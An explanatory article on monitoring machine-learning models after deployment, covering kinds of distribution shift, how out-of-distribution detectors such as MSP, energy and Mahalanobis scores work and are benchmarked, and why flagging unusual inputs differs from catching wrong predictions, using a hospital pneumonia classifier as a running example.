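# Monitoring machine-learning models after deployment: why out-of-distribution detection is not enough

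## Background: how a model's data and accuracy can change after release

A machine-learning model is a function that developers fit to past examples and then apply to new cases. Before release, they measure its accuracy on examples not used in training. That accuracy holds for later cases only to the extent that they resemble the test examples. Monitoring after deployment means tracking the model's inputs and outputs to detect when new cases have become less like the test examples or when the model has begun to make more mistakes.

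Medicine uses many such models. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical models degrade, reports that by March 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed 1,016 AI-enabled devices that met its requirements for sale. In a simple example, a hospital uses a classifier to estimate the probability of pneumonia from each chest X-ray. An image counts as positive when that probability passes a fixed threshold. The classifier passed its tests and now reads 100 images a day. Nobody alters it after release, so any later change in its accuracy must come from a change in the patients, the X-ray machines, the disease, or what doctors count as pneumonia.

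### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

The training distribution is the population of cases, with their relative frequencies, from which the training data came. Write X for an image and Y for its correct answer, pneumonia or no pneumonia. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every pairing of the two, and it splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

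Here P(X) is how often each kind of image appears, and P(Y | X) is how likely pneumonia is given the image. P(Y) is how common pneumonia is, and P(X | Y) describes what images of patients with and without pneumonia look like. A distribution shift is any change in the joint distribution of X and Y, usually called "drift" when it happens over time. Kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

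In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. The hospital gets different images, but any given image still has the same correct answer. The usual example is a new scanner. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* describes a possible replacement in which the two scanners run side by side for a while and the new one gradually takes over, while the classifier keeps the thresholds its developers tuned on the old one.

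A new scanner, however, fits the definition of covariate shift only approximately. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) treats the patient's real anatomy as an unobserved variable between the disease and the image. A change of patients alters the anatomy being scanned, while a change of scanner alters how anatomy is turned into pixels, which the paper calls acquisition shift. Suppose that a faint haze appeared on the old scanner only when there was fluid in the lung, but the new scanner produces the same haze in healthy people. The same image then has a different likely diagnosis, so P(Y | X) has changed too. Guan and colleagues give a cleaner example of covariate shift, in which a model trained on elderly patients is applied to younger ones under the same diagnostic rules.

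Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. In an epidemic, for example, pneumonia becomes more common, but each case looks as it did before. Suppose that 5 in 100 patients normally have pneumonia, and that a hazy patch appears in 60% of patients with pneumonia and 6% of those without. Of 100 patients, 3 then have both the patch and pneumonia, and 5.7 have the patch alone, so about 34% of patients with the patch have pneumonia. If an epidemic raises the number with pneumonia to 20 in 100, these figures become 12 and 4.8, and about 71% of patients with the patch have pneumonia. A classifier that still assigns them a 34% risk now understates it by about half, even though what it learned about the disease's appearance is still correct.

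The example also shows that P(Y | X) changes under label shift, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) records in its table of the kinds of shift. By formal definition, label shift therefore overlaps with concept drift. The difference is that concept drift changes the diagnosis a given patient would receive. In the epidemic, every patient would have had the same diagnosis a year earlier, but more of the patients with ambiguous images are now sick.

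In concept drift, the correct answer for the same input changes. Suppose a medical society revises its definition of a disease so that a faint shadow on an X-ray, which used to count as normal, now counts as an early stage. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift and see no clear remedy for it without assumptions about how the labelling changed, so the hospital may have to label its data again. The change is also hard to notice because the X-rays themselves look the same as before. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes a form of concept shift in which the labels change but the distribution of the inputs does not.

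Which of these shifts a hospital should expect depends partly on where its labels come from. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. If a radiologist assigned the label by reading the image, the edit could have changed it. The image therefore causes the label, and the main concerns are a change in the patients or in how radiologists read images. If the label is a laboratory result, the edit would not have changed it. In that case the disease causes the image, and the main concerns are a change in how common the disease is or in how it appears in the body. Labels taken from radiology reports fall somewhere between, because the radiologist may also have seen the laboratory results.

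Papers define these terms differently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls any change in P(X) covariate drift and reserves "pure covariate drift" for cases where P(Y | X) does not change. A pandemic can plausibly cause both label shift and concept drift. Guan and colleagues give an outbreak as their example of label shift, whereas *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives COVID-19 as an example of concept drift, since people with milder illness used hospitals less and admissions moved towards high-risk patients.

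### Three different questions

Someone responsible for the classifier could ask whether a particular image is unusual, whether the stream of images has changed, or whether the classifier has become less accurate. Each question needs different data to answer, but the three are easy to confuse because they all sound like asking whether something is wrong.

| Question | What it is about | Are true labels needed? |
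|---|---|---|
| Is this input unusual? | One case | No |
| Has the stream of inputs changed? | A population of cases | No |
| Has the model become less accurate? | A model on a population | Yes, or assumptions that stand in for them |

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector assesses one case at a time, giving each input a score and flagging it when the score passes a threshold. Guan and colleagues define an anomaly strictly, as an input that occurs in current use but lies outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs that could occur in it at all. A knee X-ray sent to the chest classifier by mistake is an anomaly under this definition, but a lung disease found in one training patient in 50,000 is not. Many doctors would still want a warning about the disease, and where to draw the line is disputed. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection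 Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a popular family of detectors does not really test whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. These detectors measure how uncertain a classifier is, or how far an input's features lie from familiar ones, and treat that as the same thing.

For the stream, the comparison is between two sets of cases: recent ones and reference data, the past cases that serve as the standard. In the notation of Guan and colleagues, the monitor raises an alarm when

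δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε

where δ is some measure of the difference between the two distributions and ε a threshold fixed in advance. No single image has to be odd for this to happen. If the share of patients under 30 doubles, every one of the day's 100 images may be perfectly ordinary.

An alarm of this sort does not identify the cause. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes in the population from faults in the pipeline that records it, and note that both can cause the same change in the data. At the hospital, a software update that exports every image with the wrong contrast could be mistaken for a new scanner. A changed population may require retraining the model, while a broken export needs to be repaired.

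Accuracy needs a comparison of another kind. Guan and colleagues say that a model f has degraded when

m(f; D_t) < m(f; D_val) − δ_m

where m is a measure of performance such as accuracy, D_t the labelled cases from the current period, D_val the labelled cases that served as the baseline before release, and δ_m the loss that the hospital is prepared to tolerate. A shift that pushes the model below this line is harmful, and other shifts are harmless, however large they look in the data. The formula cannot be computed without correct answers for the current period. For the case where there are none, the same review describes a check on whether the mix of the model's predictions has changed, and files it under "model monitoring". That check really belongs with the question about the stream. If positive results rise from 5 a day to 20, the classifier may be failing, or it may be reading an epidemic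 correctly.

A single stray knee X-ray is unusual, but it barely changes the day's overall statistics. Revising the definition of a disease can lower a model's accuracy from one day to the next, even when no individual image is unusual and the overall mix of images stays the same.

### Why the true labels are missing

Calculating the classifier's accuracy over the past week requires knowing which of the 700 patients had pneumonia, and usually nobody knows yet. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) note that an outcome or diagnosis may come days, weeks or months after the image, and that routinely paying people to label images can be too expensive. Leest and colleagues mention similar delays in finance, where card fraud may come to light only with a later chargeback and a borrower may default months after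 the lending decision.

Some labels never arrive. If a classifier wrongly marks an X-ray as clear, the patient goes home without the further test that would have revealed the mistake. The labels that do arrive can therefore mislead. Castro and colleagues describe this problem in skin cancer, where doctors order a biopsy only when the first examination raises suspicion, so a dataset with biopsy results does not represent skin lesions in general. For the same reason, a hospital using the X-ray classifier would hear more about false alarms than about missed cases.

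A model's output can also affect the data used to judge its accuracy. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that in clinics the system's recommendation may alter the outcome. If a correct warning leads to early treatment and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the warning may look false in the records.

A cheaper and faster source of labels is the radiologist's written report, from which a language model or other program can extract a diagnosis. But the extraction makes errors of its own, and these can also change over time. Kore and colleagues give the example of obese patients, whose clinical notes contained more negative language in earlier research. If the share of obese patients rises, a program that reads the notes may become less accurate at producing labels. The classifier's measured accuracy would then fall, and the hospital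 could not easily tell whether the classifier or the labelling program had got worse.

This is why people look for substitutes for measured accuracy. The most common is to track the inputs and treat a change in them as a sign of trouble. Leest and colleagues (2026), citing earlier work, write that engineers rely on such signals even though they correlate only weakly with losses of performance. If that is right, tracking inputs is a poor substitute, and people keep using it because they can compute it right away.

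### The claim that OOD detectors neglect time

OOD detectors are appealing for monitoring because they need no true labels when in use and many already exist. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, researchers at the FDA and two universities, question whether the detectors suit the job in a February 2024 preprint, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (also the source of the figure of 100 X-rays a day). They write that most methods in the literature are tailored to the phase before deployment, "focus on the output" and "often overlook the temporal aspect". They add that only a handful of studies had applied methods for tracking quality over time to AI monitoring, and that those studies were mainly theoretical.

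The journal version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024), appeared that September with the sentence reworded. The new sentence still describes most methods as "tailored for the pre-deployment phase", but it now states that they overlook drift monitoring and omits the phrase about output. That phrase was confusing because the same paragraph explains output monitoring as tracking the difference between the model's output and the true target. An OOD detector that works from a classifier's outputs uses its probabilities without using the target.

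The claim is a judgement about a body of literature. The people who make it give no count of methods as support, and they go on to offer a method that fills the gap. Two other sources describe a similar habit in the testing of medical models. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), a discussion document without the force of guidance, states that many AI-enabled devices are evaluated mainly through retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing surroundings. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes most clinical AI as tested on one retrospective dataset, with no mechanism for monitoring after publication. Neither source discusses OOD detectors specifically, so they make the claim more plausible but do not establish it.

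Even if the claim is correct, time is only part of what is missing. A hospital that recorded its detector's scores every day and plotted them could tell whether the stream had changed, but it still wouldn't know whether the classifier had become less accurate.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, divides monitoring into continuous verification, which checks whether the assumptions made during development still hold, and continuous validation, which checks whether the model achieves its intended results. Verification includes OOD detection, which looks for single problem cases, and drift detection, which works on batches. Validation includes performance monitoring. For the X-ray classifier, verification would check whether the images are still adult chests from familiar scanners, and validation would check whether the classifier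 finds the patients with pneumonia.

Whether a check needs labels does not determine which category the survey puts it in. The survey places concept drift detection under verification, although it depends on correct answers that are often hidden, and places label-free performance estimates under validation. The distinction between verification and validation does explain why a hospital might want both kinds of check. Leest and colleagues cite practitioners' reports that some shifts do no harm and that some failures occur without a detectable shift.

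## How out-of-distribution detectors work and how they are tested

Most OOD detectors work on top of a classifier that its developers have already trained. For images, the classifier is usually a neural network, and its calculation has two parts. The earlier layers turn the pixels into a long list of numbers, the features, which summarise the content of the image. The last layer combines the features into one number per class, the class score or logit, and a formula called softmax converts the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A detector takes the features or the class scores, computes a single number from them, and compares that number with a threshold. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a standard test for such detectors, write the rule as

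G(x) = OOD if S(x) ≥ λ, and in-distribution if S(x) < λ

where x is the image, S(x) its score and λ the threshold.

The threshold can be set from reference data alone. *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for the DataEval software library, describes a detector that measures how far an image's features lie from their nearest neighbours in the reference set. The library computes the same distance for every reference image and sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of those distances. The hospital could do the same with 2,000 of last year's chest X-rays. If it sets λ so that 95% of them score below it, about 5% of ordinary images will score above it, which at 100 images a day means about five false alarms a day. Setting λ at the 99th percentile would reduce that to about one a day, but the detector would miss more unusual images.

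### Three common scores

Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the usual baseline, is the probability of the class that the classifier considers most likely. If the class scores are z_1, …, z_K, then

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

MSP = max_k p_k

The method assumes that a classifier should not assign a high probability to any class when an image is unfamiliar. A low MSP therefore suggests that the input is OOD, and 1 − MSP can serve as S(x) in the rule above.

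The energy score uses the same class scores but skips the division:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

A familiar image should produce a large score for at least one class, which makes the sum large and the energy low. An unfamiliar image should produce small scores for every class, and therefore a higher energy. Some versions divide the class scores by a constant called the temperature, which equals 1 here.

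Suppose the pneumonia classifier gives an X-ray a class score of 4 for "no pneumonia" and 1 for "pneumonia". Then exp(4) is 54.6, exp(1) is 2.7, and their sum is 57.3. MSP is 54.6/57.3, or 0.953, and the energy is −log(57.3), or −4.05. A second X-ray has class scores of 1 and −2. The exponentials are 2.72 and 0.14, with a sum of 2.85. MSP is again 0.953, but the energy is −1.05. MSP depends only on the gap between the two class scores, which is 3 in both cases, whereas energy also depends on how large the scores are. A detector based on energy could therefore flag the second X-ray and pass the first, but one based on MSP would treat both the same way.

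That extra information is useful only if familiar images get larger class scores than unfamiliar ones. Standard training doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards correct probabilities, and adding the same number to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The Mahalanobis score uses the features instead. Someone first runs the training images through the network and computes the average feature vector μ_c for each class c, together with a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For a new image with features e(x), the score is its squared distance from the nearest class average:

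M(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Li and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the distance, so a high number means a familiar image. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in directions where the training images vary little. Suppose there are only two features, which are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An image 2 units from the average on the first feature has a squared distance of 2²/1² = 4. An image only 0.5 units from the average on the second has a squared distance of 0.5²/0.1² = 25, so it counts as far more unusual.

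The three scores also differ in what a user needs to compute them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) classifies MSP and energy as needing no preparation before an input arrives, and Mahalanobis as needing a calibration step. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) notes that some practitioners have no stored features or tuned constant and so cannot use methods that need them. A hospital that bought its classifier may receive only the final probability, which is enough to compute MSP. Energy requires the class scores, and Mahalanobis requires the network's features and a set of training images.

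### Testing a detector on two datasets

*Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, describes the usual test, which treats one dataset as in-distribution and others as OOD. Researchers train a classifier on the in-distribution dataset, mix its test images with images from the other datasets, and check how well the detector's scores separate them. For example, CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. Zhang and colleagues pair it with "near-OOD" images of other objects, such as bottles and apples, and with "far-OOD" images, such as handwritten digits and textures. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, they found it hard to tell near from far by content, so they grouped the OOD datasets by how badly detectors did on them.

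In these tests, "out-of-distribution" generally means that an image belongs to none of the classes the classifier knows, which is narrower than being drawn from a different distribution than the training data. For a pneumonia classifier trained on chest X-rays, a knee X-ray qualifies, but a chest X-ray from a new scanner does not, because it still belongs to one of the two classes, pneumonia or no pneumonia.

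One standard measure, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Suppose two OOD images score 0.9 and 0.6 and four ordinary images score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the eight possible pairs, seven are in the right order, so the AUROC is 87.5%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

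The false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR@95, measures a detector at a single threshold, and papers define it in two ways. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positives. They set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of OOD images, and FPR@95 is the share of ordinary images it wrongly flags. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, treat ordinary images as the positives. Their threshold lets 95% of ordinary images through, and FPR@95 is the share of OOD images that also get through.

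Lower is better under both definitions, but the same number means different things for the hospital. With an FPR@95 of 30% under the first definition, the hospital would have to flag 30 of every 100 ordinary X-rays to catch 95% of the OOD ones. Under the second, it would flag 5 of every 100 ordinary X-rays and miss 30% of the OOD ones. The hospital can set the second threshold using its own past X-rays, but to set the first it needs a collection of OOD images similar to those it will receive later.

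### What recent tests found

Researchers still use the OpenOOD test. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) compares 18 detectors on OpenOOD's standard networks, and *OpenHAIV* (2025) mentions an extension of the test for vision-language models, which match images with written labels. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to medicine and ran 24 detectors on microscope images of cells, video frames from gallbladder surgery, and brain scans. The AUROC figures for the three scores above follow, rounded to whole percentages.

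| Score | ImageNet, near-OOD (Zhang and colleagues) | ImageNet, far-OOD (Zhang and colleagues) | Medical, near-OOD average (Gutbrod and colleagues) | Heart and abdomen scans sent to a brain-scan model (Gutbrod and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76 | 85 | 53 | 78 |
| Energy | 76 | 89 | 49 | 70 |
| Mahalanobis | 55 | 74 | 79 | 100 |

MSP and energy did better than Mahalanobis on photographs but worse on medical images. On near-OOD medical images, they did about as well as guessing. A hospital that chose a detector by its results on photographs would probably have chosen a poor one.

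Gutbrod and colleagues trace part of the failure to misplaced confidence. When their model for recognising surgical instruments answered "grasper" for familiar images, its average probability was 79%, compared with 94% when it gave the same answer for frames of robotic instruments from kidney surgery on pigs. A detector that uses low confidence as a sign of an OOD input will therefore tend to rate the robotic frames as more ordinary than the familiar images. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that feature-based detectors work better in medicine because medical images vary less than photographs and the models have fewer classes, so the features of each class may form tighter clusters, but they leave this to further research.

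The ImageNet figures in the table date from 2023 and use an older network, ResNet-50. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors with eight image classifiers, most of them newer and larger. On their own new dataset, recent versions of the Mahalanobis score, which first scale all feature vectors to the same length, gave the lowest FPR@95 for six of the eight classifiers. This goes against Li and colleagues' remark a year earlier that simple scores such as MSP tend to match the best methods. But the lead over the next-best detector was only 2.1 points for ResNet-50 and 2.8 for the largest network.

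The choice of OOD dataset made much more difference than the choice of detector. With one strong classifier and the best of the 21 detectors picked separately for each dataset, the share of OOD images that the detector missed ranged from 1.2% for photographs of plants to 48.2% for the hardest of the older datasets. It was 65% on a new dataset that Rozumnyi and colleagues built from mistakes in ImageNet itself, such as a Denison barb (a small freshwater fish) labelled "electric ray". They started with 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any class. Annotators found that 655 showed something outside the 1,000 classes and 962 showed a known class after all. They could not settle on a label for the other 980, so people also have trouble deciding which of the hardest images are OOD.

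The same results show why a good AUROC can be a poor guide to how a detector performs in daily use. The best AUROC was 83.3% on the hardest older dataset and 84.2% on the new one, but the share of OOD images the detector missed was almost 17 percentage points higher on the new one. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag far more ordinary images than a hospital could tolerate.

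### What the test settles in advance

A benchmark has to fix several things that nobody controls after release, including the share of OOD inputs. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet test uses 45,000 ordinary images, and the largest of its OOD datasets has 49,000. In a hospital, OOD images may be one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Gupta and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark's equal numbers of known and OOD classes as unrealistic. AUROC and FPR@95 compare rates within the ordinary and OOD groups, so they do not depend on the share of OOD inputs. They therefore do not measure what fraction of flags will be correct.

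The kind of OOD input in a test is also known beforehand, and detectors can benefit from that because many have settings to tune. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier papers tuned them on the test images, including the OOD ones, which makes results look better than they are. OpenOOD v1.5 provides separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test. This is fairer, but a hospital has no such sample of the unexpected inputs it will receive next year. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* separates a detector's reported gain into a part that remains when the OOD dataset changes and a part that does not. It also notes that there is no general theoretical guarantee that a rule fitted to one kind of OOD data will work on another.

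Two experiments show how much detection improves when the OOD data is known in advance. Li and colleagues recomputed the Mahalanobis score from 32 directions in feature space, which they chose using one OOD dataset. Detection improved on that dataset but became significantly worse on two others. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave vision-language models extra labels for things outside the ImageNet classes and counted an image as OOD if it matched one of them. When a language model guessed these labels, the best vision-language model still let through 51% of the OOD images. When the researchers supplied the true names of the objects in the OOD images, the figure fell to 6%. The model could already distinguish most of these objects from the known classes, but it needed the right labels to detect them as OOD.

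Researchers also disagree about which images a detector should flag. In a stricter version of their test, Zhang and colleagues add altered images of known classes, such as a blurry dog, to the ordinary ones. Flagging the blurry dog counts as an error, because a good classifier should still recognise it. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that in medicine a detector often should flag such changes. Training data are scarce and a classifier may cope badly with a new scanner, so a warning may be more useful than trusting the classifier to cope. Among their brain scans, Mahalanobis separated scans of a different type or from a different scanner with an average AUROC of 96%. MSP reached 37%, and a result below 50% means that the altered scans tended to get more confident answers than the ordinary ones. By Zhang and colleagues' standard, Mahalanobis would still be the worse detector, because it flags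 scans from a new scanner.

Detectors also have an easier time in tests than in deployment because people can choose a threshold, or a detector, after seeing the answers. Finding the threshold that catches exactly 95% of OOD images requires knowing which images are OOD. Rozumnyi and colleagues' range of 1.2% to 65% has a similar flaw, since it uses the best detector for each dataset, chosen after the results were known. They do this deliberately, to show that their dataset is hard for every method, but a hospital must commit to one detector and would often do worse.

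Finally, the order of the images does not affect the result. Suppose a test contains 1,000 X-rays, of which 50 come from a faulty machine. The AUROC is the same whether these 50 are scattered over ten days or all arrive on the last afternoon. To the hospital, the second case is an equipment failure that needs immediate attention. Noticing it requires tracking scores or flags over time, as control charts do.

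### How many flags are right

The share of OOD inputs matters most when someone has to act on the flags. Suppose a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, and 1% of inputs are OOD. Of 1,000 X-rays, or ten days' work, 10 are OOD and 990 are ordinary. On average, the detector flags 9.5 of the OOD X-rays and 49.5 of the ordinary ones, so 9.5 of its 59 flags, or 16%, are correct.

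In general, if π is the share of OOD inputs, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then the share of flags that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The detector in the next table has d = 95% and f = 5% throughout. Only the share of OOD inputs changes.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | OOD inputs flagged, per 1,000 inputs | Ordinary inputs flagged, per 1,000 inputs | Share of flags that are right |
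|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 49.95 | 2% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 95% |

The last row resembles a benchmark with equal numbers of OOD and ordinary images, where almost every flag is correct. In the first row, the hospital would still get about five flags a day, but only about one flag every ten days would be for a real OOD image. Staff who check 50 ordinary X-rays for each OOD one may well stop checking carefully.

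These rates are also optimistic. On Rozumnyi and colleagues' new dataset, the best detector for their strong classifier missed 65% of OOD images while flagging 5% of ordinary ones. If 1% of the hospital's images were OOD and as hard to detect as those, the detector would on average catch 3.5 of the 10 and still wrongly flag 49.5 ordinary images, so fewer than 7% of its flags would be correct.

Raising the threshold helps, because ordinary images produce most of the flags. If 1% of inputs are OOD and the detector catches 95% of them, the false-positive rate would have to fall below about 1% for half the flags to be right. But a higher threshold also catches fewer OOD inputs, and how many fewer depends on how far apart the scores of ordinary and OOD inputs are.

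Whether 16% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If a radiographer only has to glance at six flagged images a day, the five false alarms take little time. But if each flag holds back the result until a doctor has read the image, the detector needlessly delays results for one in twenty ordinary patients.

### Inputs that have no correct answer

Screening single inputs makes most sense when the classifier cannot be right. If someone sends a knee X-ray to the pneumonia classifier, it will still return a probability of pneumonia, and no value would be useful. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) call this a novelty threat in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey covering systems such as self-driving cars. One of their examples is a dog that crosses the road in front of a car whose vision model has no class for dogs. They add that the system's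 response should not depend on a better estimate of the correct class, since the model has no correct class. For the knee X-ray, the sensible response is to withhold the result and return the image to the sender.

Other kinds of monitoring are badly suited to catching a knee X-ray sent to a pneumonia model. A knee X-ray has no true pneumonia label, so waiting for labels won't reveal the mistake. Drift tests can miss it too because, according to DataEval, a batch can pass while containing a few anomalies. An OOD detector needs only the image and a threshold, and it can catch the knee X-ray before anyone acts on the result.

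Detectors can also avoid the base-rate problem if the mismatch is gross. When Gutbrod and colleagues sent heart and abdomen scans to the brain-scan model, Mahalanobis reached an AUROC of 100%, as the table of scores shows. With such a detector, a hospital could set the threshold just above the highest scores in its reference data and get very few false alarms while still catching the mismatched scans, even if they were only one in a thousand.

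This success does not extend to every detector or setting. On the same heart and abdomen scans, MSP reached 78% and energy 70%. Mahalanobis reached only 51%, little better than guessing, when the surgical model received images from inside the bowel and from eye operations, even though both are very different from gallbladder surgery. A hospital would therefore do well to test a detector on the kinds of images it expects to receive by mistake, such as knees, hands and X-rays taken from the side, before relying on it.

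A detector may not need the classifier to catch the crudest mistakes. Gutbrod and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple methods based on the spread of brightness in the input did about as well as methods that use a network's deeper layers or its final output.

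## Why an unusual input is not the same as a wrong prediction

A hospital that puts an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector in front of its pneumonia classifier usually wants protection from wrong diagnoses, but the detector only flags unfamiliar images. This helps only if the classifier is right about familiar images and wrong about the others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) dispute that assumption in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They argue that a runtime monitor, a component that checks a model while it is in use and rejects whatever looks unsafe, should reject wrong predictions, and that "out-of-distribution" is only a proxy for "the model is wrong here".

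### The scope of a model

Write f(x) for the classifier's answer on image x and Ω(x) for the correct answer. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of the model as the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A model's scope is the set of inputs it predicts correctly. Out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection is the task of rejecting every input outside this set and accepting every input inside it. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would reject every input that does not come from the training distribution, even if the classifier gets it right. If a hospital retrains its classifier on the same X-rays and the new version makes different mistakes, the scope and the ideal OMS monitor change, but the set of OOD images stays the same.

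OMS detection does not require new detectors, because MSP, energy and Mahalanobis scores can be used for both OOD and OMS detection. Guérin and colleagues describe OOD and OMS as two ways of evaluating a monitor. To evaluate a monitor under OMS, a researcher runs the classifier on labelled test images, marks each prediction right or wrong, and checks how well the monitor separates the right predictions from the wrong ones.

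Detecting OOD inputs and detecting wrong predictions require different decisions for two kinds of input. The first is an OOD input that the classifier gets right, such as an X-ray from a new scanner. A good OOD detector rejects this image, and the hospital loses a useful result. The second is a familiar input that the classifier gets wrong, such as an ordinary chest X-ray with a faint early pneumonia, which a good OOD detector accepts even though the hospital then receives the wrong answer.

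It is hard to say where OOD begins, as an experiment with brightness shows. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test pictures in steps and gave them to a standard neural network. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the original pictures, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. If the pictures at factor 2 count as OOD, a perfect OOD detector would reject about four correct answers for every wrong one, but if they count as in-distribution, it would let through about three times as many errors as on the original pictures.

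Guérin and colleagues doubt that a better definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) would make its boundary clear. They cite earlier work which found that new images almost never lie between the training images in a mathematical sense, so only the training images are unambiguously in-distribution. Asking people to label the OOD images does not help much, because the images people find difficult are not necessarily the ones a network gets wrong. Out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection avoids this boundary because it depends on whether the model's prediction is right or wrong. It still needs a correct answer to compare with, and for the most heavily altered pictures the correct answer is uncertain. For example, Guérin and colleagues ask whether one very bright picture of a dog still shows a dog.

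### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

To find out how much the mismatch matters in practice, Guérin and colleagues used three image collections as in-distribution data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which is similar but has 100 classes, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They paired each with nine OOD datasets. Three contained images from new classes, three contained test images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained test images with adversarial changes, which an attacker computes to make a network fail. They tested each of the 27 pairs with two network architectures, for 54 scenarios in total.

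The researchers then simulated a perfect OOD detector, which is easy in a test because they know which dataset each image came from. It rejected every OOD image and accepted every ordinary one. In the median new-class scenario, it still let through more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed a larger share of errors on the altered images and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

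Even 7% is a flattering figure, because it depends on how many OOD images the test contains. When the OOD images show new classes, the classifier gets all of them wrong. If π is the share of OOD inputs and e the classifier's error rate on ordinary ones, a perfect OOD detector catches this share of all errors:

π / (π + (1 − π)e)

Suppose half the images are out-of-distribution (OOD), and a classifier gets all of them wrong, along with 7.5% of the ordinary ones. A perfect OOD detector would catch 93% of the errors. If only 1% of a hospital's chest X-rays are OOD and the error rate on ordinary ones is the same, then out of 1,000 X-rays, the classifier gets all 10 OOD images wrong, along with about 74 of the 990 ordinary ones. The detector would catch 10 of these 84 errors, or 12%, and miss those on ordinary X-rays.

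Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. Four used MSP or energy, each with and without ReAct, a method that caps unusually large feature values before the network computes its class scores. The fifth was Mahalanobis, and the sixth was Outside-the-Box, which draws the smallest boxes that contain the features of the training images and rejects any input whose features fall outside them. They used a statistical test on every pair of monitors to check whether one was consistently better across the 54 scenarios at catching OOD images, and then did the same for catching errors.

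The two comparisons gave different rankings. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out similarly at catching OOD images. ReAct's benefit was also clearest when monitors were judged on catching errors. A hospital that chose its monitor from a table of OOD results could therefore choose the wrong one. Neither ranking shows how the monitors would do with thresholds set in advance, because the researchers used the best-performing threshold for every monitor that needs one.

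Making errors the target also changes how to fit a monitor. A network makes some mistakes even on its own training data. One network used by Guérin and colleagues misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and fitting a monitor to all 50,000 treats those 127 as examples of safe inputs. When they left out misclassified training images, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average, up from 75%, with almost no increase in the share of false alarms among its rejections.

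### Why real detectors miss OOD inputs as well

Guérin and colleagues argue that even perfect OOD detection would not be enough. Li and colleagues add that the usual detectors cannot come close to perfect detection, because they rely on a classifier that has only learned to tell its own classes apart. Some detectors use the classifier's features and others its uncertainty, but neither gives the probability that an input came from a different distribution.

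In their example of a feature-based failure, they trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it learned to classify with 95% accuracy. They then gave it pictures of dogs. Separating cats from vehicles had not required any features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the features of the two animals overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. A better distance formula could not help much, because the features did not contain the necessary information. Similarly, a pneumonia classifier might have no feature that separates a rare tumour from an ordinary patch of pneumonia.

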